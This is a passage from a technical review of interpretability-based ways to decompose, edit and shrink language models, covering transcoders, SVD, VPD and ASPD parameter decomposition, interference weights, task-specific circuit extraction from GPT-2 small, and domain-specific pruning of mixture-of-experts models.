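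Accuracy is the other obstacle. Paulo and Belrose found that replacing one MLP in Pythia-160M with an ordinary transcoder raised the loss to that of a model trained on about a quarter of the data. They expected that replacing every MLP would make the model unusable, so they didn't try it. Small errors add up. If 17 replacements each left the top prediction unchanged 96% of the time, and their errors were independent, all 17 together would leave it unchanged only 50% of the time.

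Image models show the same weakness. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier stayed close to its normal accuracy with transcoders in its late layers but lost accuracy when they were used in all layers and for all parts of the image. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studied in the image generator FLUX.1-schnell. The pictures kept their composition, objects and style but lost fine detail such as textures and sharp edges. Small errors may matter more in a language model, where a single wrong token can change the answer.

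Puzzle had the same problem with separately trained pieces and fixed most of it by training the assembled model as a whole. Developers could do the same with transcoders, but the features might then change their meanings or start correcting one another's errors, which would make them a less accurate description of the original model. For now, people run transcoders alongside the original model to study it.

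## Splitting weight matrices into simple components

A transcoder has weights of its own, so its features need not correspond to anything in the layer it imitates. Methods that split the original weight matrices try to avoid this problem. The standard mathematical tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one components:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

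Each component reads the input along $v_i$ and writes along $u_i$, with a strength given by its singular value $\sigma_i$. The read directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the write directions. Truncated SVD keeps only the $r$ strongest components. No matrix of rank $r$ has a smaller total squared difference from $W$ than the sum of these components.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 numbers. Each component needs 4,096 numbers for its read direction and 4,096 for its write direction, with the singular value multiplied into one of them, so $r$ components need $8{,}192\,r$ numbers. The components therefore take less storage than the original matrix only when $r$ is below 2,048. Keeping 3,000 of the 4,096 components would take 46% more storage than the original matrix, while keeping 1,024 would take half as much as the original.

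A smaller cut in rank can be enough to shrink the matrices when many of them share the same directions. In the Nemotron experiment mentioned earlier, Bercovich and colleagues used a related technique, replacing the experts' shared coordinates with a smaller number of mixtures. This limits the rank of every expert matrix and immediately makes each one smaller, because all the experts use the same mixtures. However, the loss rose, and the final model did not include this change.

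### Why the strongest directions can be the wrong ones

SVD is computed from the matrix alone, without using the vectors that pass through it. Suppose a matrix multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1. SVD ranks the component for the first coordinate higher. But if the first coordinate is always zero in the model's vectors, keeping only that component makes the output zero.

Right angles cause another problem. Suppose a matrix does two jobs. One reads the direction $(1, 0)$ and writes to the first output coordinate, and the other reads $(0.6, 0.8)$ and writes to the second. Together they make

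$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

SVD instead splits this matrix into two components that each blend the two jobs. The stronger one, with a singular value of 1.26, writes equal amounts to both output coordinates, and the weaker one, with a singular value of 0.63, writes equal and opposite amounts. SVD can't return the jobs themselves because their read directions are not at right angles. It also can't return more components than the matrix has rows or columns, but a model that uses superposition may fit more jobs than that into one matrix.

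If the components don't have to be orthogonal, a matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one components in infinitely many ways, so choosing one requires another rule. Parameter decomposition chooses components according to how removing them changes the model's output.

### From APD to VPD

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from 2025, splits all of a network's weights at once. It aims for components that add up to the original weights, with few active on any input and each involving as few matrices and ranks as possible (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*). An APD component can span the whole network, so storing one takes as much memory as the network. Storing a hundred components of a 67-million-parameter model would take 6.7 billion numbers.

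Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), published later the same year, splits each matrix separately into rank-one components, which take much less memory to store. A second network predicts which components are necessary for each input, and training checks these predictions by randomly weakening the other components. Researchers applied SPD mainly to toy models, and once to part of GPT-2 small.

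Weakening components at random misses some combinations that damage the model's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for such combinations in decompositions trained without this search, they found some that made the output worse than random guessing. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (abbreviated VPD because an earlier method is called APD), includes the search in training. It also adds a penalty to discourage individual components from performing several unrelated functions.

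### What VPD requires of its components

VPD's components and a remainder $\Delta$ must add up exactly to the original weights, and training keeps $\Delta$ small. The model should need as few components as possible for any one token, and each component should be simple.

The most demanding requirement is that removing any combination of the components a token does not need, wholly or partly, must leave the output unchanged. Testing only the removal of all of them together is easier, but it misses components that cancel each other. Suppose component A adds 3 to the logit of "mat" and component B subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so the easier test would classify both as unimportant. But removing only B multiplies the odds of "mat" by about 20. The stricter test correctly classifies both as important, because the output depends on the balance between them.

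The causal importance function is an eight-layer transformer that gives every component a score $g$ at every token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). Its input is the vectors entering all 24 of the studied model's weight matrices, across the whole text. The dimensions in the paper imply that it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the studied model.

During training, each component's strength is

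$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A component with $g_c = 1$ always stays at full strength. One with $g_c = 0.3$ can have any strength from 0.3 to 1, and one with $g_c = 0$ can disappear entirely. The remainder $\Delta$ always has an importance of 0.

The training loss has five terms:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{stoch}} + 0.0002\,L_{\text{imp}} + 0.0001\,L_{\text{freq}} + 10^7 L_\Delta$$

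$L_{\text{stoch}}$ and $L_{\text{adv}}$ both measure the KL divergence between the outputs of the original model and the weakened one. The values of $r_c$ are random for $L_{\text{stoch}}$, while for $L_{\text{adv}}$ an optimiser adjusts them to maximise the divergence. In the example with A and B, random values shift the logit by 1 on average, while the worst choice shifts it by 3. The gap is much wider with thousands of components, because random errors mostly cancel, whereas the optimiser can find values that make the errors add up.

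$L_{\text{imp}}$ keeps the number of needed components low by penalising $|g|^p$ for every component and token. The exponent $p$ starts at 2, which makes the optimisation easier, and falls to 0.4 during training. At $p = 2$, two components with scores of 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5, while a single component with a score of 1 has a penalty of 1. At $p = 0.4$, the total for the two components rises to 1.52, so training favours one component with a score of 1 over two with scores of 0.5.

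$L_{\text{freq}}$ discourages components that serve two unrelated roles. A rank-one component can serve one role when its input is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions. $L_{\text{imp}}$ does not favor separating the roles, because its penalty is the same for one component needed for 100 tokens as for two components needed for 50 tokens each. $L_{\text{freq}}$ multiplies the number of tokens by a logarithm that grows with that number, so the penalty is $100\log_2 101 \approx 666$ for the single component and $2 \times 50\log_2 51 \approx 567$ for the pair. The last term, $L_\Delta$, is the average squared entry of $\Delta$.

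Even good decompositions would fail the test if the search for damaging removals were unlimited. Suppose 1,000 inactive components each add a random 0.01 or $-0.01$ to a logit. With all of them present, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 0.3 in size. Removing all the negative ones raises it to about 5. When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same $r_c$ for a whole batch of texts, so that it has to find systematic faults instead of exploiting the noise in a single text.

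### The decomposed four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 components across the 24 matrices of their 67-million-parameter model, and 9,972 ended up in use. Processing a token requires 205 components on average, 92 of them in the last layer and only 19 in the second.

How well the decomposition reproduces the model depends on the treatment of the components a token does not need:

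| Components present at each token, without $\Delta$ | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, for comparison | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random strengths between $g$ and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, at strength $g$ | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with $g$ above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

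Removing every component with an importance of 0 does more harm than leaving random amounts of them in, so as a group they still contribute something. Training also never directly optimizes for removing them all. Bushnaq and colleagues left out that objective on purpose, because a decomposition can score almost perfectly on it through shortcuts unrelated to the model's computation.

The masked scores seem reasonable compared with the 10% that Gao and colleagues reported for GPT-4, since VPD replaces all 24 matrices while their autoencoder was applied at a single layer. But the models differ greatly in size, and the comparison assumes that both used their training compute equally well.

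VPD's main weakness is that it does not meet its own requirement that unneeded components be removable in any combination. In the strictest test, which searches for the worst combination of removals, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability could not have a divergence above 10.8, so the weakened model was confidently wrong after 160 and 320 steps. It is still unclear how much robustness is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that this depends on which removals people will want to make in practice, but they also expect that better training could make VPD much more robust.

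Weaker tests can still be badly misleading about which components a prediction needs. For the text "The princess lost", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. One search, which tested components with all the others removed, found six that raised this to 0.895. But when an optimiser chose which of the other components to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that required the prediction to withstand such choices kept 150 components.

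Other results are more encouraging. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of components available to VPD from half to four times the original, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the size of the transcoder, often because broad features had split into narrower ones.

VPD also applies to attention, which transcoders do not decompose. In the second layer, one query component and one key component are active on nearly every token and together direct attention to recent tokens. Ablating the query component sharply reduces this attention. Both components have substantial weight in several heads, so a researcher who studied one head at a time would see only part of this behaviour.

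### Editing the model by hand

If a component really does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a component in the third layer's MLP that becomes active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its write direction $u_c$ with

$$-\alpha\,\frac{w_o}{\lVert w_o\rVert}$$

where $w_o$ is the direction that raises the logit of the letter "o" and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The minus sign is there because this component's input is negative on emoticons, so the two negatives cancel. The edited model turns emoticons into surprised faces, ":o", with no training.

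*Paper Summary*, a short account by VPD's developer, Goodfire, describes the edit's side effects as similarly low to those of fine-tuning, though with a performance gap. The detailed comparison used LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. A LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around the emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. A LoRA trained on 947 examples did better than the edit on both. The researchers had chosen emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to them. The edit is good evidence that this component's label is accurate, but it doesn't show that most behaviours are as easy to change.

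### Comparing VPD with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the methods by replacing all four MLPs of the same model at once, either with transcoders or with the VPD components for those layers. The VPD version had lower loss at equal numbers of active parts, whether they counted those parts per module or per MLP output. It also had lower loss when they matched the number of parameters in the active parts.

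That comparison favours VPD because its training optimises the whole model's final output, whereas ordinary transcoders learn to reproduce each layer's output. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a clear advantage. Much of the original gap came from the training objective, so the result is weak evidence that splitting weights is more efficient than fitting a substitute.

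VPD kept one advantage over transcoders trained on the final output, in that it did not overfit its training objective as they did. These transcoders can be trained under three conditions: with clean vectors from the original model, with vectors that already contain earlier transcoders' errors, or with only one layer replaced at a time. A faithful substitute should do about equally well in all three, but the transcoders did best in the conditions they had trained for.

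To test readability, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several texts that activate a component and one that does not, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did about as well with VPD components with importance scores above 0.1 as with ordinary transcoder features, and better than with features from transcoders trained on the final output.

### Tying components to activation features

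VPD's main training signal comes from the model's final output, which is a long way from an early matrix in a deep model. Activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), introduced in September 2026 by Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, uses a signal at the matrix itself. It learns a set of sparse features of the residual stream, as an autoencoder does, and pairs each feature with one rank-one component. The component is switched on only when its feature is active:

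$$\hat y = \sum_c \mathbb{1}[s_c > 0]\,(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

Here $x$ is the vector entering the matrix, $s_c$ is the activation of feature $c$, and $\mathbb{1}[s_c > 0]$ is 1 when the feature is active and 0 otherwise. The loss is

$$L = \lVert Wx - \hat y\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert r - d(s)\rVert^2$$

where $r$ is the residual stream vector and $d(s)$ its reconstruction from the features. The first term makes the components reproduce the matrix's output. The second makes the features describe the stream, so that the component's on-off switch has a meaning of its own. A TopK rule keeps an average of 32 features active per token, which replaces the usual sparsity penalty.

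A transcoder is a special case of this formula, in which the second term is removed and each feature detects exactly the direction that its component reads, so that $s_c = v_c \cdot x$. Each component then contributes $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$ when $v_c \cdot x$ is positive and nothing otherwise, which is $\mathrm{ReLU}(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$. This is a transcoder without biases, applied to one matrix instead of a whole MLP. ASPD is more flexible because a component can switch on in response to one direction and read another.

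The equivalence also shows that ASPD drops VPD's ablation tests and its requirement that the components add up to the weights. ASPD's components approximate what the matrix does to typical vectors, so they are more like fitted substitutes for the matrix than pieces of it.

Cao and colleagues compared ASPD with VPD and a transcoder of this kind on one matrix in each of three models:

| Model | Method | Odd-one-out accuracy | Overlap between components | Editing precision |
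|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | ASPD | 0.68 | 0.01 | 3.1 |
| | Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| | VPD | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ASPD | 0.62 | 0.03 | 2.7 |
| | Transcoder | 0.29 | 0.10 | 4.3 |
| | VPD | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | ASPD | 0.57 | 0.03 | 6.7 |
| | Transcoder | 0.60 | 0.05 | 2.5 |
| | VPD | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Random guessing gives an odd-one-out accuracy of 0.2. Overlap is the share of token types that two components have in common, so a lower value means less repetition. To measure editing precision, Cao and colleagues deleted the components that most affected a chosen feature of the matrix's output, then calculated what share of the total change was in that feature. The table gives this share relative to deleting random components, so a value of 1 is no better than chance.

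VPD did badly on the two larger models. Counting only importance scores above 0.1 raised its accuracy on GPT-2 to 0.53 but left it at 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. The comparison may understate what VPD can do, because Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty weight for all three models, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this weight is one of VPD's most sensitive settings. Cao and colleagues also tried adjusting it automatically during training, but this made little difference.

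The editing scores are low in absolute terms. Even in Qwen, where ASPD did 6.7 times better than chance, only about 5% of the total change fell on the chosen feature. The three measures in the table also do not test whether the components reproduce the model's predictions or survive the ablations that VPD trains for.

The two sets of aims may conflict. When Cao and colleagues added a random ablation loss to the transcoder, its odd-one-out accuracy on Qwen fell from 0.60 to 0.22. Perhaps the loss needs better tuning, or perhaps a model can't gain or lose the most readable components independently. Cao and colleagues still think ablation training could be valuable, and leave it for later work.

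Cao and colleagues also applied ASPD less widely than the mention of an 8-billion-parameter model suggests. They decomposed only one attention matrix in Qwen. GPT-2 small was the only model in which they decomposed every layer's matrices, splitting 72 matrices into 442,368 components.

### Recovering a known circuit

The full GPT-2 decomposition could be checked against a circuit that researchers had already mapped. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Some of its attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others pass this on as a signal to avoid the repeated name, and a final group copies the remaining name to the output.

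To find which components feed which, Cao and colleagues scored each pair by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_2\,g_1\,(v_1\cdot x)\big]\;(u_1 \cdot v_2)$$

where component 1 comes earlier in the model, $x$ is its input, and $g_1$ and $g_2$ are 1 when the components are on. The average shows whether the two are active together, and $u_1 \cdot v_2$ shows whether the second reads what the first writes.

The links matched the known circuit. The strongest inputs to the head that signals which name to avoid included a layer 3 component that responds to repeated names and a layer 5 component that responds to repeated sequences. Deleting one query component and one key component from that head's weights largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name.

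ASPD's training used no information about this circuit, which makes the match more convincing. But the researchers knew what they were looking for when they interpreted the components, and an unfamiliar circuit would be harder to recognise. Some components were also too broad. For example, one represented "the token after a name", but the circuit requires "the token after John".

### Weights that do nothing useful

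Multiplying one component's write direction by another's read direction gives a virtual weight, the strength of the direct connection between them. A large virtual weight may be an accident of superposition rather than part of the model's algorithm. Turner and colleagues at Anthropic call a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour an interference weight. In August 2026 they demonstrated such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters.

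The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so the direct connections from input tokens to output tokens form a 4,096 by 4,096 table, the same size as the matrix in the SVD example. But the residual stream is only 256 numbers wide, which limits the table to a rank of 256. About 2.1 million parameters determine the table's 16.8 million entries, so training can't set each entry separately, and strengthening one connection also changes unrelated ones.

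One of the training texts contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "E" follows "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but other connections usually outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues measure a weight's helpfulness by how much the loss rises when they remove it. This takes a great deal of computation, so they also use a cheaper measure, effectiveness, which estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities:

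$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big]$$

$a$ lists how much the weight adds to each token's logit, and the variance counts each token in proportion to its probability $p$. Adding 2 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.0001 gives 0.0002. Adding 0.5 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.3 gives 0.026, over 100 times as much. By this measure, the weight from "IN" to "utions" was about 1,000 times less effective than the strongest weights from "IN".

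To study the whole model, they replaced its MLP with a transcoder and calculated every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and outputs, about 331 million. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were nearly all helpful, but those in the middle range were a mix of helpful and harmful, so effectiveness alone can't separate the two.

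Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing the interference would leave a model sparse enough to interpret. But nearly half of a random sample of weights was helpful on average, which corresponds to about 158 million weights in a one-layer model. Keeping only the clearly helpful weights would still leave tens of millions to interpret. They conclude that choosing better components is more promising than improving the filter.

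They expect similar interference between the components that APD and VPD find. ASPD's pair score partly protects against this because it requires both components to be active together, but a connection can meet that condition without affecting the output. Deleting the components and checking what happens, as Cao and colleagues did for one head, gives stronger evidence than the score.

### Whether the components make a smaller model

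None of Bushnaq and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, or Turner and colleagues report building a smaller model from their components. Truncated SVD shrinks a matrix by design, but these newer methods make their models much larger. ASPD's components for GPT-2 small contain about 1 billion numbers, 12 times as many as in the 72 matrices they describe. Even without 85% of its virtual weights, the one-layer model has about 50 million left, compared with 2.9 million original parameters.

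VPD comes closer because each token needs only 205 components, which together contain less than 3% as many numbers as the original matrices. But the components needed change from token to token, and selecting them requires a network eight times the size of the model.

A developer could instead delete the components that are needed for hardly any tokens and do without the importance function. In the second layer, the query matrix has 15 components in use, so storing them would take 23,040 numbers instead of 589,824. Storing all 848 components in use in that layer would take about a third of the layer's original storage. But storing the 3,709 in use in the first layer would take more space than its original matrices, and storing the 3,472 in the last layer would save little if anything. Bushnaq and colleagues do not report how well the model works with the unused components permanently removed.

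## Extracting the part of a model that performs one task

Task-specific extraction keeps the components of a model needed for one task and deletes the others. Most compression methods instead try to preserve the model's full range of abilities, even though a program that only sorts support tickets doesn't need knowledge of medieval history. In 2021, Quintin Pope made an early proposal to extract useful sub-networks from trained models, such as one that models human values. Researchers have since tried extraction on tasks that are much easier to define, from completing an acronym to solving mathematics problems.

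The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect examples of the task.
2. Score each head, MLP, neuron or expert by how much the model's output on those examples depends on it.
3. Delete the components with the lowest scores.
4. Run what remains by itself and test it on new examples.

Krishnakumar and colleagues used sub-networks as starting weights for further training, but an extracted part should ideally work as it is or after a little recovery training.

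The most direct score comes from ablating a component and measuring how much the loss changes. This takes one test per component, which is too slow for a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Attribution estimates all the changes from a single gradient:

$$\hat s = \left|\nabla L(\theta)\cdot(\theta'-\theta)\right|$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $\theta'$ is the same weights with those of the component set to zero. The formula assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the loss depends on one weight as $(w-1)^2$ and training has brought $w$ to 1. The slope there is zero, so the estimate is zero, but setting the weight to zero raises the loss by 1. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) compared the two scores in Llama-3.2-1B on a logarithmic scale and found a correlation of 0.80 for neurons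 but only 0.05 for coordinates of the residual stream.

### A circuit that runs by itself

Researchers who look for a circuit usually keep the whole model and overwrite the outputs of the components they want to exclude. This doesn't make the model smaller, and the overwriting slows it down. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo instead deleted the excluded components from GPT-2 small and ran the remainder without retraining it.

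They start at the last layer and work backwards through the heads and, optionally, the MLPs. If $f$ is the original model, $g$ the model as pruned so far and $g'$ the same model with one more component ablated, they delete the component for good when

$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,g')-\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,g)<\alpha$$

With $\alpha=0.02$, the procedure removes a head whose ablation raises the divergence from 0.10 to 0.11 but keeps one whose ablation raises it to 0.15. The limit applies to each deletion separately, so a hundred deletions that each raise the divergence by 0.01 could together raise it by 1.

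How much of the model can be removed depends heavily on the type of ablation. Suppose a head adds about 3 along some direction on every prompt. Zero ablation removes this value, which later layers depend on. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over the examples, so it has little effect on later layers. Because the average is a fixed vector, it can be stored in place of the head's four weight matrices. On the acronym task, zero ablation could remove only about 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed.

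García-Carrasco and colleagues chose three tasks whose circuits researchers had already mapped by hand. One is to give the last letter of a three-letter acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". Another is the puzzle about Mary, John and the drink. The third is to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. A preprint version, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits* (2024), adds the changes in accuracy and running time:

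| Task | Parts pruned | Accuracy | Change from full model | Parameters removed | Running time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | Heads | 99.9% | +9.3 | 33% | 84% |
| Acronyms | Heads and MLPs | 78.6% | −12.0 | 64% | 86% |
| Names | Heads | 100.0% | +2.9 | 29% | 58% |
| Names | Heads and MLPs | 96.5% | −1.7 | 72% | 83% |
| Later year | Heads | 100.0% | 0.0 | 33% | 78% |
| Later year | Heads and MLPs | 99.8% | −0.1 | 83% | 88% |

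One model pruned for the acronym task kept every MLP but only 2 of the 144 attention heads, and still got every test example right. The largest cut removed 83% of the parameters, leaving roughly the equivalent of three MLPs and two heads. These percentages exclude the token embedding table, which was not pruned. Counting the table, the largest cut removed a little over half of GPT-2 small.

For comparison, the researchers distilled GPT-2 small into students of similar size with random starting weights. The students scored 2–13% on the acronym and name tasks and 78–93% on the year task. They trained only on the datasets used for extraction, which are far too small to train a language model from scratch. The comparison is therefore good evidence that extraction needs little data, but it doesn't show which method would work better with plenty of data.

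The tests are also very narrow, because all the prompts for a task follow one template, with the important words in the same positions. An averaged head output can therefore contain information about the template, and the submodel may fail when the same question is worded differently. On the year task, a model can also score 100% by always answering "99".

The submodels also kept only 20–57% of the heads in the circuits that researchers had mapped, though they included very few heads from outside those circuits. Some of the missing heads contribute little, and others can be replaced by their average output. These omissions are fine for someone who wants a fast acronym model, but a researcher who studied the submodel would miss part of how GPT-2 performs the task.

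### Why a narrow skill may need broad training

Extraction is useful when developers cannot get good results by training a small model on only the task they care about. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show when such training fails. The task uses parity, which is 1 if a list of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Parity is hard to learn because even knowing 15 of 16 random bits does not help predict the answer.

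Each input has 64 task bits and four control bits, and each control bit is assigned its own group of four task bits. When only one control bit is on, the answer is the parity of its group. When all four are on, the answer is the parity of all 16 bits in the groups. For example, if the groups contain 1, 2, 3 and 1 ones, the total is 7, which is odd, so the answer is 1. A network can also compute this in two steps, by finding each group's parity (1, 0, 1 and 1) and then taking the parity of those four numbers.

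Michaud and colleagues trained 40 small networks on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined task, which made up a fifth of the training. Within two billion examples, 27 of them learned the combined task, most of them within 200 million. Another 40 networks trained only on the combined task, and none learned it within two billion examples.

This is probably because the simple tasks teach the first step, after which the second is easy. The effect of depth supports this. The successful networks had two hidden layers. With one, only 19 of 40 networks learned the combined task, and they took longer. Widening that layer to match the larger network's parameter count didn't help; only 16 of 40 succeeded.

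The researchers describe the task as fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars work without training on a broad collection of text. The extra training here also covered only prerequisites for the combined skill. The experiment gives reason to expect that a programming model needs to learn arithmetic or logic first, but it provides little evidence about whether the model needs to learn medieval history.

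### Skills that share neurons

If narrow training fails, a developer can train a broad model and extract the skill from it. This would be easy if each skill had its own neurons. To test whether it does, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and one task that combines them. They then deleted the neurons that mattered least to the first family's combined task and briefly retrained the network.

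In many networks, retraining also partly restored the second family's combined task, even after the heaviest pruning that still preserved the first family's. The retraining was too short to teach the task from scratch, so some of the computation for it must have remained in the neurons kept for the first family. The overlap varied a lot with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the second skill cleanly.

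A penalty during extra training made the skills easier to separate. The group lasso adds up the lengths of the neurons' weight vectors:

$$R=\sum_g \lVert\theta_g\rVert$$

Two neurons with weight vectors of length 3 and 4 have a penalty of 7. One neuron of length 5 has the same sum of squared weights but a penalty of 5, so training tends to concentrate a skill in fewer neurons. After this training on the first family's combined task, the network tolerated heavier pruning, and the second family's skill didn't return at any level of pruning.

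*Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* applies a similar idea much earlier, by keeping most of a model's weights at zero throughout training. Researchers can then prune the model down to a small circuit that performs one task and interpret that circuit. However, sparser weights make the model less capable, and the method is difficult to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

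Michaud and colleagues also looked for separable skills in a real language model. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B for Python code, removing neurons and residual stream coordinates either by attribution score or at random, and then retrained it on Python. Pruning by attribution gave a better starting point, but the advantage disappeared during retraining. In one comparison, when the model pruned by attribution had recovered the original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model's loss was 1.301. Either Llama has no distinct set of Python neurons or attribution can't find it.

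Nick Cammarata of Goodfire is more hopeful about neurons. His audit of Qwen3-32B found that about 90% of them seemed to have one main job, according to a summary in *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026). Both findings could be true, since a neuron that tracks open brackets has one job but is useful in Python, mathematics and ordinary prose.

### Pruning, distillation and training from scratch

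Even though skills overlapped, pruning was the most efficient way to get a small specialist network in the same study. The first comparison used networks that recognise handwritten digits, and the narrow task was recognising even digits. To reach 97% accuracy with a given number of neurons, pruning a large trained network took fewer training examples than distilling it or training a new one. Distillation and training from scratch couldn't reliably reach that accuracy with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, but heavy pruning could reach it with fewer.

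Michaud and colleagues compared versions of Llama-3.2-1B that were pruned and retrained for Python with two sets of new models. One set learned from Python text alone, and the other also learned to imitate Llama-3.1-8B. At a given size, the pruned models needed much less data than either set to reach the same loss.

As in the Pythia study, the savings exclude the training of the source model. The distilled students started from random weights, so the result doesn't show how pruning compares with distilling into a small model that has already had general training. Michaud and colleagues call the finding tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so it is unclear whether pruning specialized the models or only made them smaller.

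### Experts as ready-made parts

Mixture-of-experts models look easier to divide, because their experts are already separate and mostly idle. If a developer deletes an expert, the router can choose among the rest, and no other matrix has to change shape. Deleting idle experts barely reduces the arithmetic per token, but it saves memory, which is often the main obstacle to running these models.

Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this on DeepSeek-R1 in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*. They first deleted the experts that ranked highly for one domain but not for two others. Deleting the mathematics experts lowered the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 77.1 to 67.3. The science score fell by only 1.7 points, and the programming score rose by 2.0.

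To build a specialist, they give the full model 25 questions from a domain and record what happens as it answers them. The score of expert $i$ is

$$I_i=\sum_t g_{i,t}\,\lVert e_{i,t}\rVert\,\big(1-\cos(h_t,\tilde h_t)\big)$$

where $g_{i,t}$ is the router's weight for the expert on token $t$ and $e_{i,t}$ is the expert's output. The last factor compares the stream vector before and after the routed experts add to it, much as Block Influence does for a whole layer. An expert with a router weight of 0.5 and an output of length 2 contributes 1.0 before this factor. One with a weight of 0.3 and an output of length 6 contributes 1.8, so it ranks higher even though the router gives it less weight.

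Keeping the best 128 of the 256 experts in each layer gave an average of 66.6 over eight benchmarks, compared with 67.2 for the full model. Choosing experts by how often the router used them gave 31.6, and choosing at random gave 17.4. With only 64 experts, the average fell to 45.2, but the drop varied by benchmark. The AIME 2024 score was still 72.8, while the score on a medical exam fell from 92.7 to 26.6.

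The average of 66.6 belongs to a set of specialists, each tested in its own domain. Outside it, they do much worse:

| Experts kept | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Medicine | Operating a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 77.1 | 63.3 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 40.5 |
| 128 for mathematics | 79.2 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 46.4 | 3.5 |
| 128 for programming | 38.0 | 61.1 | 39.9 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| 128 for science | 64.6 | 53.6 | 70.1 | 75.9 | 4.2 |
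| 128 for all domains together | 75.9 | 57.6 | 70.4 | 91.2 | 34.2 |

The last row shows that many experts are useful in several domains. In most of these tests, a developer who needs more than one domain would lose little by choosing a shared set. Halving the experts also let the model fit on one eight-GPU machine instead of two such machines, and it produced 2.99 times as many tokens per second on the same total hardware. Much of that speedup comes from no longer passing data between machines, so a model that already fits on one machine would gain less.

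The method can fail completely if the examples don't resemble what the model will read and write in use. When Dong and colleagues scored the experts on ordinary web text, the pruned model got zero on both mathematics and programming. Scoring them on mathematical text of the kind used in pretraining gave 29.3 on AIME, compared with 79.2 for questions with the model's own answers.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, found a similar effect at a finer scale. They scored each neuron inside the experts of six models, much as Puzzle does but with the router's weight included, and kept the top 6.25% for each domain. Two samples of text from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. The overlap also depended on the format of the text. Averaged over several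 cut-offs, multiple-choice and written-answer versions of the same subject shared 35% of their top neurons, compared with 61–67% for samples in the same format.

This work also shows a limit to selecting whole experts. For each domain, 13–23% of experts held a disproportionate share (66–83%) of the neurons that were important only to that domain. A developer who kept only those experts would lose the rest of those neurons and keep many that the domain doesn't need.

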